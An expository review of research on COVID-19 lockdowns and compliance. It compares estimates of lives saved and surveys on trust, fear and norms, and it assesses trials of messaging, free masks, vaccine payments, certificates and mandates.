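In the journal version, Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2024) report less uniform results. After the first month, growth rates "fluctuated substantially" around zero, and the differences between places, which the working paper had called relatively low, "remained high". The abstract omits the earlier warning about official measures and instead emphasises the limitations of epidemic models. They still find the early fall in growth, but the evidence that every place then settled into the same steady state is weaker.

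Small differences in the reproduction number around 1 matter because they compound. Suppose an order cuts contacts by a further 10%, and the number of people each case infects falls in proportion. After ten rounds of infection, or about two months, there are 65% fewer new infections than there would have been without the order. An order that reduces movement only slightly can therefore greatly reduce infections, unless people respond to the lower numbers by taking less care.

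This may explain why studies of infections tend to find larger effects than studies of movement. Gupta and colleagues report that most early American studies found that official measures and announcements reduced cases and deaths by 20 to 60%. Caselli and colleagues estimated that a full lockdown reduced cumulative infections by about 40% after 30 days. They found that mild lockdowns had little effect on infections and strict lockdowns had a larger one, even though the last measures introduced changed movement only slightly.

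Chudik, Pesaran and Rebucci also argued in *Early mandated social distancing does best to control COVID–19 spread* that differences in compulsory distancing helped explain the wide differences between countries' epidemics. That is plausible, but countries that acted early and firmly often differed in other ways, such as their testing systems and how many infected travellers had arrived.

### The dispute over deaths

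The most influential early estimate of lives saved came from *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), by Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues at Imperial College London. They inferred infections from deaths in 11 countries, and estimated that lockdowns reduced transmission by 81% and that official measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020.

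Their model allowed R to change only when a government introduced a measure, so it could not account for a gradual increase in public caution. The figure of 3.1 million also depends on the assumption that without official measures people would have carried on as normal while millions died, which the phone records make very hard to believe.

Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues made a related criticism of the model in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020). The model seemed to attribute falls in transmission to whichever measure came last. In Sweden, which had no lockdown, it attributed most of the fall to a ban on public events, although it estimated that similar bans had very little effect elsewhere.

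In a 2021 paper, the statistician Simon Wood reconstructed the dates of fatal infections in Britain and found that they had probably begun to fall before the lockdown of 24 March 2020. In Sweden they began to fall only a day or two later. His method has the advantage of not assuming that R changes on the date of an order, but it depends on accurate knowledge of how long people took to die after infection.

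Earlier action would still have helped. In its November 2025 report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, nearly half of the first-wave total. That estimate depends on how much of the fall in transmission the modellers attribute to lockdown. But infections were growing so fast in mid-March that anything that stopped the growth a week sooner, whether an order or public alarm, would have saved many lives.

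Arnon, Ricco and Smetters (2020) came to a similar view about the United States using a model in which people reduce their contacts when local risk rises. They argued that governments could have saved more lives at much lower economic cost by acting earlier and starting with the least costly measures.

In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (2021), Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each measure separately, using data from 41 countries. Closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing businesses with a lot of personal contact each had a large effect. Adding a stay-at-home order to these measures reduced transmission by only about a further 13%. This fits the movement data fairly well. But governments often introduced several measures within days of each other, and the estimate for each measure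 includes any voluntary caution it prompted.

At the other extreme, the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke concluded in a 2022 review that lockdowns in Europe and the United States had reduced COVID-19 deaths by an average of 0.2% in spring 2020. Their 2023 book, *Did Lockdowns Work?*, raised the main estimate to 3.2%. They compared lockdowns with a policy of recommendations alone, so they were estimating how much compulsion added to the effect of advice.

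Critics objected to the review's methods. It defined a lockdown as at least one compulsory measure, and Samir Bhatt, one of the Imperial team, pointed out that a mask mandate would count as a lockdown under that definition. The review also excluded epidemic models such as the one by Flaxman and colleagues, and a single study largely determined the 0.2% average. Excluding models that assume no voluntary caution is defensible. But the remaining studies mostly compared places with each other, and governments had often tightened the rules because their outbreaks were getting worse, which can make effective rules look useless.

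The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed a much wider body of research in 2023. It concluded that social distancing and lockdowns had repeatedly reduced transmission substantially, especially when governments combined measures and acted while infections were low. It looked mainly at transmission rather than deaths, and did not weigh the social and economic costs. Most of the studies were observational, so many of them could share the same bias.

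In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argued that American states with stricter and longer restrictions did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines were available. Their argument is a fair challenge to confident claims about long closures. The state comparison is weaker evidence about the first weeks, because the virus reached New York and its neighbours before anyone knew how widely it was spreading, and those states then imposed strict rules.

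### What would have happened without an order

Some of these estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they compare lockdowns with different alternatives. Suppose 100 people in a town die under a lockdown, 110 would have died if the government had only given advice, and 400 would have died if nobody had changed their behaviour. The lockdown prevented 75% of deaths compared with no reaction, but only 9% compared with advice. Flaxman and colleagues estimated something like the first figure, and Herby and colleagues something like the second.

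A government choosing between advice and an order needs the second figure. Nobody can observe it directly, because a country does only one of the two at a time. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which models both fear and official measures, describes fear-driven behaviour as hard to estimate because real data without such measures are lacking. Even Sweden closed some schools and banned large gatherings, and Swedes could see that the countries around them were in lockdown.

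The effect of an order also depends on when it is issued. In March 2020 an order could add little to the caution of people who were already terrified, but it may have mattered more a few months later, when they were tired or less afraid. By the second wave, however, many schools and businesses had found safer ways to stay open, so closing them again prevented fewer infections. An estimate from the first spring is therefore a poor guide even to the following winter, and a worse one to a disease that kills mostly children or spreads before anyone has heard of it.

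### Countries where staying at home costs more

Most of the detailed evidence comes from rich countries, where many people could work from home or live on savings. Caselli and colleagues found that voluntary caution contributed more to the fall in movement in rich countries than in low-income ones. They suggest that people in poor countries often could not afford to lose their income, however afraid they were. Google's data probably leave out many of these people, because the data come from smartphone owners who have agreed to share their location.

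India imposed one of the world's strictest lockdowns on 25 March 2020, with about four hours' notice. Lee, Sahai and colleagues surveyed poor and other non-migrant workers in Delhi for *Job Loss and Behavioral Change* (2020). Workers' incomes fell by 57% and their days worked by 73%. The order and the alarm around it led people to spend far more time indoors and wear masks much more often, even though they lost so much work and income.

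But many people could not comply for long. Millions of migrant workers lost their jobs and often their lodgings, and many left the cities for their home villages, some on foot. Confirmed cases in India rose from about 500 when the lockdown began to more than 180,000 by the end of May. Wider testing accounts for part of that rise, and cases would presumably have risen faster without a lockdown, but R clearly stayed above 1.

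The American border studies would be a bad guide to policy in Delhi. An order adds fairly little where people can afford to stay at home, because many will do so before the government tells them to. It may increase caution more where people cannot afford to, but the government also has to replace the income they lose by obeying it.

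## What surveys say about who complies and why

Phone records show that people stayed at home but not why. Researchers can ask people in surveys, and during the pandemic many asked about trust in government. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies of whether people who trusted political institutions behaved differently from those who did not. The studies supplied 426 estimates, based on nearly 1.5 million observations.

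The average correlations were small to moderate. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 or −1 means they move together perfectly, in the same or opposite directions. The last column of the table puts the results in plainer terms. Suppose people are split into halves by how trusting they are, and again by how compliant they are. If trust and compliance were unrelated, 50% of the more trusting half would also be in the more compliant half.

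| Outcome | Average correlation with political trust | 95% range | Share of the trusting half who are in the upper half for this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with health measures | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 54% |
| Vaccination or willingness to have it | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 53% |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.12 | 43% |
| Seeing COVID-19 as serious or risky | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.12 | 51% |

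If answers follow a bell curve, 54% of trusting people are in the more compliant half, compared with 46% of distrustful people. Knowing how much someone trusts the government therefore does little to predict whether that person will follow the rules. Across a whole population, though, even a small difference in contacts can matter, because its effect on infections compounds.

### Trust in whom, and where

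The results also depended on whom people trusted. Trust in the government correlated at 0.12 with compliance but only 0.07 with vaccination. Trust in public health authorities, such as a department of health, correlated at 0.18 with vaccination but only 0.06 with compliance, and the latter could have been due to chance. Devine and colleagues recommend that health authorities lead on messages about vaccines and governments on messages about compliance. That may be good advice, but the correlations don't prove it, since people who already favour vaccines may trust a health department for that reason.

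The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.34 in North America, 0.15 in Europe and about zero elsewhere. Fewer studies came from other regions, and none came from Africa. Devine and colleagues could not explain the difference but suggest that party politics may be part of the reason.

Evidence on Americans' trust in Donald Trump supports that suggestion. People who trusted him as president were less likely to comply or accept vaccination and more likely to believe conspiracy theories, while people who trusted other American institutions generally showed the opposite pattern. This finding is less secure than the main ones, because only 14 of the 426 estimates concern trust in a particular leader, though it fits the leading theory of why trust matters. In that theory, people who cannot judge a policy for themselves adopt the view of someone they trust. Besley and Dray argue that trust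 can serve as a form of state capacity, but the theory implies that it does so only if the trusted person wants the public to take the danger seriously.

Most of these studies surveyed people only once. *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) used PsyCorona, an international survey that also followed some people over time. In April and May 2020, 23,733 people in 23 countries reported whether they were washing their hands more, avoiding crowds and isolating themselves. Han and colleagues analysed the answers in 75 different ways, and each time people with more trust in government reported more precautions. The typical coefficient was 0.17, on a scale similar to a correlation's. After adjustment for all the other characteristics measured, it fell to about 0.12, close to the result of the meta-analysis.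 But people in countries with higher average trust did not clearly report more precautions.

In 2020, 7,785 people also answered later PsyCorona surveys, the last of which began in September. Their precautions declined over these months, but more slowly among those who had trusted the government at the start. Because the trust came before the change in behaviour, this is better evidence that trust matters than a single survey can provide. The effect was tiny, however. The rates of decline among fairly trusting and fairly distrustful people seem to have differed by a few hundredths of a point per 100 days on a seven-point scale. Han and colleagues found the effect only in middle-income countries.

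### Fear and concern for others

Fear and concern for others predict support for precautions much better than trust in government does. For *Trust in government moderates the association between fear of COVID-19*, Karakulak, Tepe and colleagues (2023) asked 12,758 people in 34 countries to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was to take precautions such as wearing masks and staying at home. Within a country, a one-point rise in fear on a five-point scale went with a 0.29-point rise in that rating. The rise was 0.15 points for each point of concern for vulnerable people, on a seven-point scale, and 0.05 points for each point of trust in government, on a five-point scale.

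Karakulak and colleagues expected trust in government to affect whether fear or concern for others mattered more. Someone who thinks the government is incompetent may doubt that her sacrifice will help anyone else, but she still has a reason to protect herself. The results went in the expected direction, but the differences were small. The coefficient for fear was 0.32 among people with low trust and 0.29 among those with high trust. For concern, it was 0.12 with low trust and 0.14 with high trust.

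The difference was larger between countries. The coefficient for fear was 0.37 in countries with generally low trust in government and 0.26 in those with generally high trust. If fear causes people to support precautions, that support may fall further in low-trust countries once people stop being afraid. The coefficient for concern did not clearly differ between the two groups of countries.

Fear and concern for others also partly substituted for each other, so each made less difference when the other was already strong. A government may therefore gain less than it expects by frightening people who are already acting out of concern for others.

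These results describe what people thought was important, not what they did. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 27, and two thirds were women. Other research differs on which motive is stronger. Karakulak and colleagues cite studies from Sweden, Germany, Norway and the United States in which concern for others mattered more than fear, and a study of Russia, Azerbaijan and China in which caring for oneself mattered more.

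### What people in Ireland did and believed

In *Promoting a nationwide collective response*, Lunn, Timmons and Robertson (2025) analysed the Social Activity Measure, an Irish survey that measured behaviour more carefully than most. It sampled 1,000 adults every two weeks from January 2021 to June 2022. In total, 8,330 people completed nearly 36,000 surveys.

Before mentioning COVID-19, the researchers asked survey respondents to recall the previous two days as if they were scenes in a film and list everywhere they had been. They then asked whom respondents had met at each place, for how long and how far apart. The researchers used these answers to work out which meetings counted as close contacts, instead of asking people whether they had followed the rules. Respondents could still lie to look good, but they would have had to invent a consistent account of two days.

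In January 2021, when people had to stay within 5 km of home unless travel was essential, 15% of adults had a close contact each day, most often at work. Contacts increased as cases fell and the government relaxed its rules. They dipped when cases rose in August and fell again when cases rose sharply in the autumn.

Contacts tended to fall when cases rose, which suggests that people were reacting to the epidemic, as the feedback models assume. If contacts had been driving the case numbers, cases should have risen shortly after contacts did. Much of this change in contacts happened while the rules stayed the same. But official appeals also became more urgent as cases rose, so the data do not separate voluntary caution from compliance with advice.

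People's behaviour followed case numbers more closely than hospital admissions or deaths, even after vaccination had made infection less dangerous. If people elsewhere also watched cases, they would have reacted sooner than models based on deaths or intensive-care numbers imply, and reacting sooner would make waves smaller. Lunn and colleagues recommend publishing a similar number in future emergencies but warn that other threats may have no number that tracks the danger so well.

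Worry about COVID-19 was the strongest psychological predictor of how much risk people took. Most people were not very worried about catching the disease themselves, and worried more about family and friends, the health service and the amount of virus in the community. The worry score therefore combines self-interest and concern for others, which Karakulak and colleagues measured separately.

Lunn and colleagues found that, after accounting for who was working, young adults took less risk than older adults as the rules eased, even though they had more to lose from staying in and less to fear from the virus. This is some evidence that they acted out of concern for others, but they may also have been following their friends' example or waiting longer for a vaccine.

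People misjudged some risks. They saw meeting one person from another household as risky, but thought a second, third or fourth added little risk, although each could be infectious. Lunn and colleagues call this "binary thinking", in which people see an activity as either acceptable or not. This is a good argument for simple numerical limits, because people who rely on their own judgement may see little reason to stop at one visitor.

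People also took less risk if they found the rules easy to follow, thought the rules made sense as a set, or had more confidence in the government. All of these predicted risk-taking much better than how likely people thought they were to be fined. That comparison cannot show what would have happened without fines, since fines may also reassure people who are willing to comply, as Levi argues.

Most Irish people did not see the Covid rules as imposed on them against their will. Lunn told a parliamentary committee that the public would generally have preferred stricter measures, according to The Journal's *Ireland's Covid measures consistently less restrictive than majority wanted*. But support for a rule does not guarantee that everyone follows it. The Journal also reported that in March 2021, when the rules banned most home visits, nearly a quarter of adults had visited another home or received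 a visitor in the previous 24 hours. That figure includes childcare, care and professional visits, many of them legal, so the share who broke the rules was smaller.

### Whether people could afford to comply

In Ireland, having a job mattered more than any other background characteristic. Workers took more risk than people who were not working, which is unsurprising because most close contacts in early 2021 happened in workplaces. Many workers presumably had little choice.

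Among people with the same working status, those of higher social standing took more risk than those of lower standing. One would expect the opposite if poverty were the main obstacle to taking care. Similarly, in the PsyCorona results, people under financial strain reported slightly more precautions (a coefficient of 0.05). Perhaps better-off people had more restaurants, trips and gatherings to return to.

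But neither result shows that everyone could afford to comply. Washing one's hands costs almost nothing and avoiding a crowd may save money, but an infected worker who isolates can lose a week's pay. Surveys that recruit people online also probably miss many of the poorest. The Delhi workers and migrants lost their incomes under lockdown, a problem that an Irish office worker deciding whether to meet a friend did not face.

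### Whether compliance wore off

People did tire of restrictions, as many experts had predicted, but other things influenced their behaviour more. In Ireland in early 2021, whether people thought preventing infection was worth the burden mattered more than how tiresome they found the rules. According to BreakingNews.ie, Lunn reported at the time that 79% thought it was worth the burden and 10% disagreed, and that measures of compliance had been rising despite people's frustration. Fatigue became more important later, but it was never among the strongest influences.

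Pandemic fatigue also affected some behaviours more than others. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) used surveys of nearly 240,000 people in 14 countries and found that mask-wearing rose steadily during 2020 while physical distancing declined. The decline in distancing slowed and partly reversed in the later months, and it was smaller in countries where people trusted one another. A mask costs little and wearing one can become a habit, but the burden of not seeing friends tends to grow.

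The rise in mask-wearing may help explain why Americans in Weitz and colleagues' phone data began moving around more before deaths had peaked. They may have been switching from staying home to an easier precaution instead of giving up.

Precautions can decline for reasons other than fatigue. The PsyCorona follow-up began in spring 2020, and in many of its countries the first wave then receded and governments relaxed their rules. People who went out more that summer may have been responding sensibly to a lower risk. To detect fatigue, researchers have to compare periods with similar danger and similar rules, and there were few such periods.

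### Norms, identity and party

In April 2020, 42 academics published an influential paper about what behavioural science could contribute to the pandemic response. *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19* (Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues, 2023) later checked 19 of the earlier paper's claims. Two teams, with 72 reviewers in total, started with 747 articles, set aside 186 as irrelevant and 43 as duplicates, and rated the evidence in the remaining 518.

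The reviewers found evidence on 18 of the claims and judged that it supported 16. They rated ten of the supported effects as small, five as medium and one as large. The table lists some of the claims most relevant to compliance.

| Claim | Rated effect | Evidence behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| People follow norms set by those close to them | Large | Mostly observational |
| Messages from trusted sources work | Medium | Surveys and some real-world studies |
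| Political polarization hinders the response | Medium | Mostly American surveys |
| Cultures that put freedom before security find it harder to coordinate | Medium | Correlations in many settings |
| A shared identity encourages action for the common good | Small | Surveys and online experiments |
| Messages about benefits to the recipient persuade people | None | Mixed experiments, no general effect in the field |
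| Messages about protecting others persuade people | None | Mixed experiments, no effect in the field |

The large effect of norms is what one would expect if most people are conditional cooperators. Similarly, the shorter summary of the Irish study, ESRI's *Promoting a nationwide collective response* (2025), ranks people's beliefs about how far others were complying well above the fear of a fine. But people's own behaviour may shape their beliefs about the norm. For example, a man who has friends round every weekend may say that everybody does it.

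The evidence that national identity affects compliance is weaker. People who identified with a group were somewhat more willing to act for the common good, but this depended on which group they had in mind, such as their nation or the European Union. Party identity had a larger effect, at least in the United States, where supporters of opposing parties reported clearly different opinions and behaviour. Endorsement by both parties might reduce that division, but the reviewers found only one study that tested this directly.

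Concern for others predicts support for precautions well, yet messages about protecting others had no overall effect. Both findings can be true because a message may not make anyone more concerned, even if people who already care behave differently from those who don't.

The score of 16 out of 18 overstates how well the evidence supports the original claims. The original paper claimed that norms work better when people expect social approval and when central members of their own group set the example. The available studies tested only whether norms matter in general, yet the reviewers counted the claim as supported and gave it their highest rating for effect size. They also counted a claim about negative emotions as supported, although no study had tested all of it. Other claims were only that something "can be effective", which is hard to disprove. Everyone on one of the two review teams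 had co-written the original paper, although the reviewers could not see one another's names or ratings.

Some people took the review as proof that behavioural science in general had been right about the pandemic. The blogger Jason Collins objected to this in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT* (2023). He did not dispute the ratings and praised the original paper's sobriety, but he argued that one sober paper cannot represent a whole field that also gave advice through newspapers and government teams.

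Collins's main example is Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the review. On 29 February 2020, Sunstein wrote that many people were more scared of the coronavirus than they had any reason to be. He relied on an experiment in which 156 students faced electric shocks. Four weeks later he argued that people could not be too careful, without mentioning his earlier view. Collins is right that a fair test would have to include advice like this. The example is especially awkward because worry later turned out to be one of the best predictors of caution.

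### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and many people probably exaggerated their compliance. This matters most if trusting people exaggerate more. Suppose 70% of both trusting and distrustful people follow a rule, and that among those who break it, 20% of the trusting and 10% of the distrustful claim to have followed it. A survey would then show 76% compliance among the trusting and 73% among the distrustful, even though the two groups complied equally. That 3-point gap is about as large as the effects Besley and Dray found for social distancing.

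The Irish method reduces this problem, and the vaccination rates it recorded matched official figures, but people who join survey panels may still be unusually cooperative. Publication bias is a smaller worry. Devine and colleagues found little sign that researchers had left weak results unpublished, though their estimates would not hold if this bias were severe.

Trust may also have been a result of the pandemic rather than a cause of compliance. In many countries trust in government jumped at the start of the pandemic, and researchers disagree about whether lockdowns or rising deaths caused the jump. Fear could have made people both trust the government and stay at home, in which case trust and compliance would be correlated even if trust had no effect. But fear probably explains little of the correlation, because people who trusted the government were hardly more likely to see COVID-19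 as dangerous.

A more serious alternative explanation is that good government raises both trust and compliance, so the two could rise together even if neither affected the other. In the PsyCorona survey, people trusted the government more when they thought it was well organised, its messages were clear and it treated them fairly. In Ireland, people who found the rules clear and coherent had more confidence in the government and also took less risk. A clear rule is easier to follow, and it makes the government that issued it look competent.

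Devine and colleagues argue that compliance is unlikely to cause trust. Their argument is reasonable but does not rule out the possibility. The direction of causation matters to a government that has already lost the public's confidence, because it probably cannot regain that confidence during an outbreak but can simplify its rules within days.

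## Trials and policy changes that tried to raise compliance

Surveys suggest that worried and trusting people comply more, but governments also need to know whether changing what they do would raise compliance. The best way to find out is to change one thing for some people and not for others. During COVID-19, researchers tested messages, masks and financial incentives this way. Governments also created less controlled comparisons when they introduced the same rule on different dates.

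A government can ask people to do something, which works only on those willing to listen, or it can order them to. Orders are easiest to enforce when officials can check compliance. Vaccination is easy to check because clinics record every dose and patients have to attend only a few times. It is harder to check whether people keep masks over their noses for hours or follow the rules at private gatherings. An order that asks for more than people think reasonable, such as wearing masks on an empty beach, may also make them respect the government less.

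### Messages from doctors and neighbours

In November 2020, American health officials advised people to stay at home for the holidays. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) tested whether videos recorded by doctors and nurses could persuade people to follow that advice. The 20-second videos ran as Facebook advertisements in 820 counties. They were shown in about three quarters of postcodes in a randomly chosen half of the counties, and in about one quarter of postcodes in the rest. The videos reached 12 million people before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas.

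In the three days before each holiday, the distance people travelled was about 1 percentage point lower in the counties with heavy coverage than in the other counties. This probably understates the effect of the videos, since some people in the other counties saw them too. On the holiday itself, people in both groups of counties were equally likely to leave home. Still, postcodes that received the videos had 3.5% fewer recorded infections in the two weeks starting five days after the holiday, with a 95% range of 0.7% to 6.2%.

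The effect was small, but advertisements are cheap, and these worked about equally well in Republican and Democratic counties. However, Breza and colleagues dropped 60 rural, strongly pro-Trump counties from the Christmas campaign because some hostile comments had made them worry about a backlash.

A government that people distrust may need to deliver its messages through people they know. When Ebola reached Monrovia, Liberia's capital, in 2014, many residents suspected that officials had invented or exaggerated the disease to attract foreign money. In August the government used soldiers and police to seal off West Point, a crowded slum. Residents clashed with them, a teenage boy died of gunshot wounds, and the government lifted the quarantine after ten days.

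The government also sent volunteers from door to door to explain the disease and ask people to take precautions. In *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings*, Tsai, Morse and Blair (2020) surveyed residents of Monrovia during the epidemic and compared those the campaign had reached with those it had not. Residents it had reached reported taking more precautions, and they expressed more support for unpopular control measures and more trust in the government. Tsai and colleagues think the volunteers were convincing because they came from the communities they visited, where neighbours could hold them to account.

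The visits were not randomly assigned, so the volunteers may have reached people who were already more cooperative. Tsai and colleagues used several methods to address this problem, but the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide. It suggests that a government can regain some trust during an outbreak, at least when trust is very low to begin with.

### Free masks in Bangladesh

*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that began in November 2020 with about 342,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. In half the villages, staff gave households free masks and explained why they mattered. Local leaders and imams wore masks and encouraged others to, and promoters approached people without masks in public. Observers counted how many people wore masks in places such as markets and mosques.

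In the villages with the programme, 42% of people wore a mask properly, compared with 13% in the other villages. People in the programme villages also kept their distance slightly more often (29% compared with 24%), so masks do not seem to have made them careless.

In some villages the researchers added text-message reminders, rewards for the village, signs on people's doors or appeals to altruism. None of these clearly increased mask-wearing further. Every village in the programme had free masks, leaders who set an example and reminders in public, so the trial could not show how much each contributed to the main effect. If most people are conditional cooperators, seeing neighbours in masks probably helped as well.

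The effect on infections is much less certain. Staff took blood samples from people who reported symptoms, and Abaluck and colleagues estimated that the programme reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%. The reduction was 11% in villages given surgical masks, with no clear effect in villages given cloth ones.

Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) challenged this estimate in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial in Bangladesh*. The two groups had almost the same number of confirmed symptomatic infections, 1,086 with the programme and 1,106 without it. The infection rate was lower in the programme group because staff had enrolled about 9% more people in it, 178,322 compared with 163,861. Staff often knew which villages were getting masks, and may have tried harder to enrol people in those villages. If the extra people were less likely to be ill or to report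 symptoms, the rate could have been lower even if the programme prevented no infections.

This criticism hardly affects the result for mask-wearing, because a 9% imbalance cannot explain why the share of people wearing masks tripled. The trial is therefore good evidence that a programme can change behaviour, though its evidence on how much illness this prevented is weak.

### Payments for vaccination

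The best evidence on payments comes from Sweden. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, recruited 8,286 people aged 18 to 49 as their age groups became eligible for a vaccine. They offered some participants 200 kronor, about $24, for getting a first dose within 30 days, and checked official records to see who did. Without the offer, 71.6% were vaccinated in time. The offer raised this by 4.2 percentage points, with similar effects on people of different incomes and backgrounds.

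Other participants listed people who would benefit from their vaccination, wrote down arguments for it or took a quiz about vaccine safety. Together these exercises seemed to make people slightly more likely to say they would get vaccinated but had no clear effect on whether they did, so researchers who measured only intentions might have recommended the exercises.

Offering everyone $24 would cost about $430 for each additional person vaccinated, because most of the money would go to people who would have been vaccinated anyway. Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that this money passes from the government to its citizens, so society does not lose it.

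Some people feared that payments would make vaccination look dangerous or turn a good deed into a transaction. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* tested this by following up the Swedish participants, using official records to check whether those offered money for a first dose later took a second dose without payment. The results ruled out even small harm to later vaccination, morals or trust.

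A German trial had less encouraging results. Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, studied all 41,548 adults in a medium-sized city and found that payments had no direct effect on whether people took a first dose, a second dose or a booster. People who lived with someone who had been offered money were less likely to get a booster than people in the control group. Perhaps these household members resented being left out, or concluded that a booster was not worth having without payment. The Swedish follow-up would have missed such an effect because it looked only at participants.

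Timing may partly explain the difference between the two trials. The Swedish offer reached people who had just become eligible, many of whom needed only a reason to get vaccinated soon. Money is less likely to work on people who have had months to decide against a vaccine. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review of the research, finds little evidence that payments backfire, but predicts that the gains will be short-lived because payments do not change what people think of vaccines. A government that pays for one dose may therefore have to pay again for the next.

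### Vaccine certificates and mandates

A vaccine certificate lets its holder into places such as restaurants, gyms and stadiums. Some governments accepted a recent negative test or proof of recovery instead. Certificates fall between asking people to get vaccinated and ordering them to, because people can still refuse but face some inconvenience if they do.

Canada's ten provinces announced vaccine certificates at different times between early August and late September 2021. In the weeks after a province's announcement, about 66% more people got a first dose than would have if the province had followed the trend in provinces that had not yet announced one. There was no clear further increase when the certificate requirement took effect.

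By the end of October, vaccine certificates had led an estimated 979,000 additional Canadians to get a first dose, or 2.9% of those eligible (90% range: 425,000 to 1,266,000 people). But more than 80% of eligible people had received a first dose before the certificates were announced, so the extra doses went mostly to people who had been putting off the decision or resisting. In Saskatchewan, they went to about a quarter of the people who were still unvaccinated.

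The estimated gains in Europe were larger. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* estimates that certificates raised the share of the population with at least one dose by 13.0 percentage points in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany by the end of 2021. These figures depend on an estimate of how many people would have been vaccinated without certificates, which is harder to make for a whole country than for one province among ten.

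The German figure is the least certain. Researchers at the University of Oxford, led by Melinda Mills, compared six countries that introduced certificates with 19 others. They found that vaccination rose strongly in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, where coverage had been below average. They found no significant effect in Germany, where coverage was already high, or in Denmark, where vaccines were in short supply. Even in the more favourable estimate, the German effect became clear only in late November, when the government extended the certificate requirement to workplaces.

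The increase was greatest among people under 30. Where certificates applied only to nightclubs and large events, it was greatest among those under 20. Certificates therefore seem to have given young people a reason to get vaccinated when fear of the virus had not persuaded them.

Most other research has found similar results. The review *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* found that 12 of 16 studies linked certificates to higher uptake.

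Outright mandates have a weaker record. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* covers eight countries and finds that vaccinations rose after certificates in all of them, but that mandates had mixed results. Italy's mandate was followed by a delayed or temporary increase, while in Austria daily doses kept falling. But Austria introduced its mandate after most willing people had already been vaccinated, so doses would probably have fallen anyway. *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue* reports that the Austrian government never fined anyone for remaining unvaccinated and withdrew the mandate after the issue had increasingly polarised society, so it was also a poor test of compulsion.

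### German surveys on crowding out

The economist Katrin Schmelz expected compulsion to make people less willing to comply voluntarily. In her first study, *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020), she surveyed 4,799 Germans in the spring of 2020. She asked how far they would agree to follow each of five measures if the government strongly recommended it, and how far if the government enforced it.

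Enforcement did not make people more willing on average to follow any of the measures, as it should have if they were mainly worried about free-riders. For a contact-tracing app, 51% agreed if it was voluntary and 29% if it was compulsory. Support for vaccination and limits on contacts was also lower under enforcement, while support for masks and travel limits was no different. Depending on the measure, 25% to 40% of people were less willing when it was compulsory, a pattern economists call control aversion.

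People who distrusted the government were more control-averse. More surprisingly, people who trusted others were too. Schmelz suggests they expected their fellow citizens to behave well without orders and took enforcement as an insult. Older people who had lived under communism in East Germany were less control-averse than West Germans of the same generation on every measure except masks.

*Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) followed 2,653 of these Germans until autumn 2020. Full support for being vaccinated under a mandate fell from 44% to 28%, although daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Support for voluntary vaccination hardly changed, so people had apparently turned against compulsion rather than the vaccine.

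Schmelz and Bowles give three reasons why ordering people to get vaccinated might make them less willing to do so voluntarily. People may resent losing freedom. They may stop seeing vaccination as a moral decision, since the state has already made it for them. They may also take the order as a sign that the vaccine is unattractive or that the government does not trust them.

Ordering people to get vaccinated may also weaken the influence of seeing others choose to do so. In Schmelz and Bowles's model, people become more willing to get vaccinated as more of their neighbours do. Suppose that 30% want the vaccine before anyone has had it, and that every further 10% vaccinated persuades another 6%. Voluntary vaccination then rises from 30% to 48% to 59%, and eventually to 75%. If distrust reduces the initial figure to 20%, vaccination levels off at 50%, so a 10-point gap at the start grows to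 25 points.

Seeing someone get vaccinated is less persuasive if they had no choice. Suppose that under a mandate only 15% of people want the vaccine at first, and every 10% vaccinated persuades only another 5%. If the state vaccinates 90%, 60% will be content with it and 30% will have been vaccinated against their will. These numbers are invented, but the model has the same features. The mandate still protects far more people than a voluntary programme that stops at 50%, so even in this model compulsion can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks.

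### Less willing but vaccinated

Certificates mostly raised vaccination, although the German surveys seem to predict that they would fail. One explanation is that the surveys and the vaccination records measured different things. Schmelz deliberately asked people whether they agreed with being vaccinated, not whether they would obey. A man who resents a certificate but gets vaccinated to go to the gym is correctly counted as crowding out in her survey and as a success in the vaccination records.

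People are also bad at predicting how they will respond. Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022), in *Payments and freedoms*, asked 782 unvaccinated Germans in April 2021 whether they would get vaccinated in various circumstances. The promise of greater freedom did not change their answers, and money made a clear difference only at €3,250 or more. Yet a payment of $24 led some Swedes to get vaccinated that summer. The review *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* similarly found more consistent increases in actual vaccination than in people's stated intentions.

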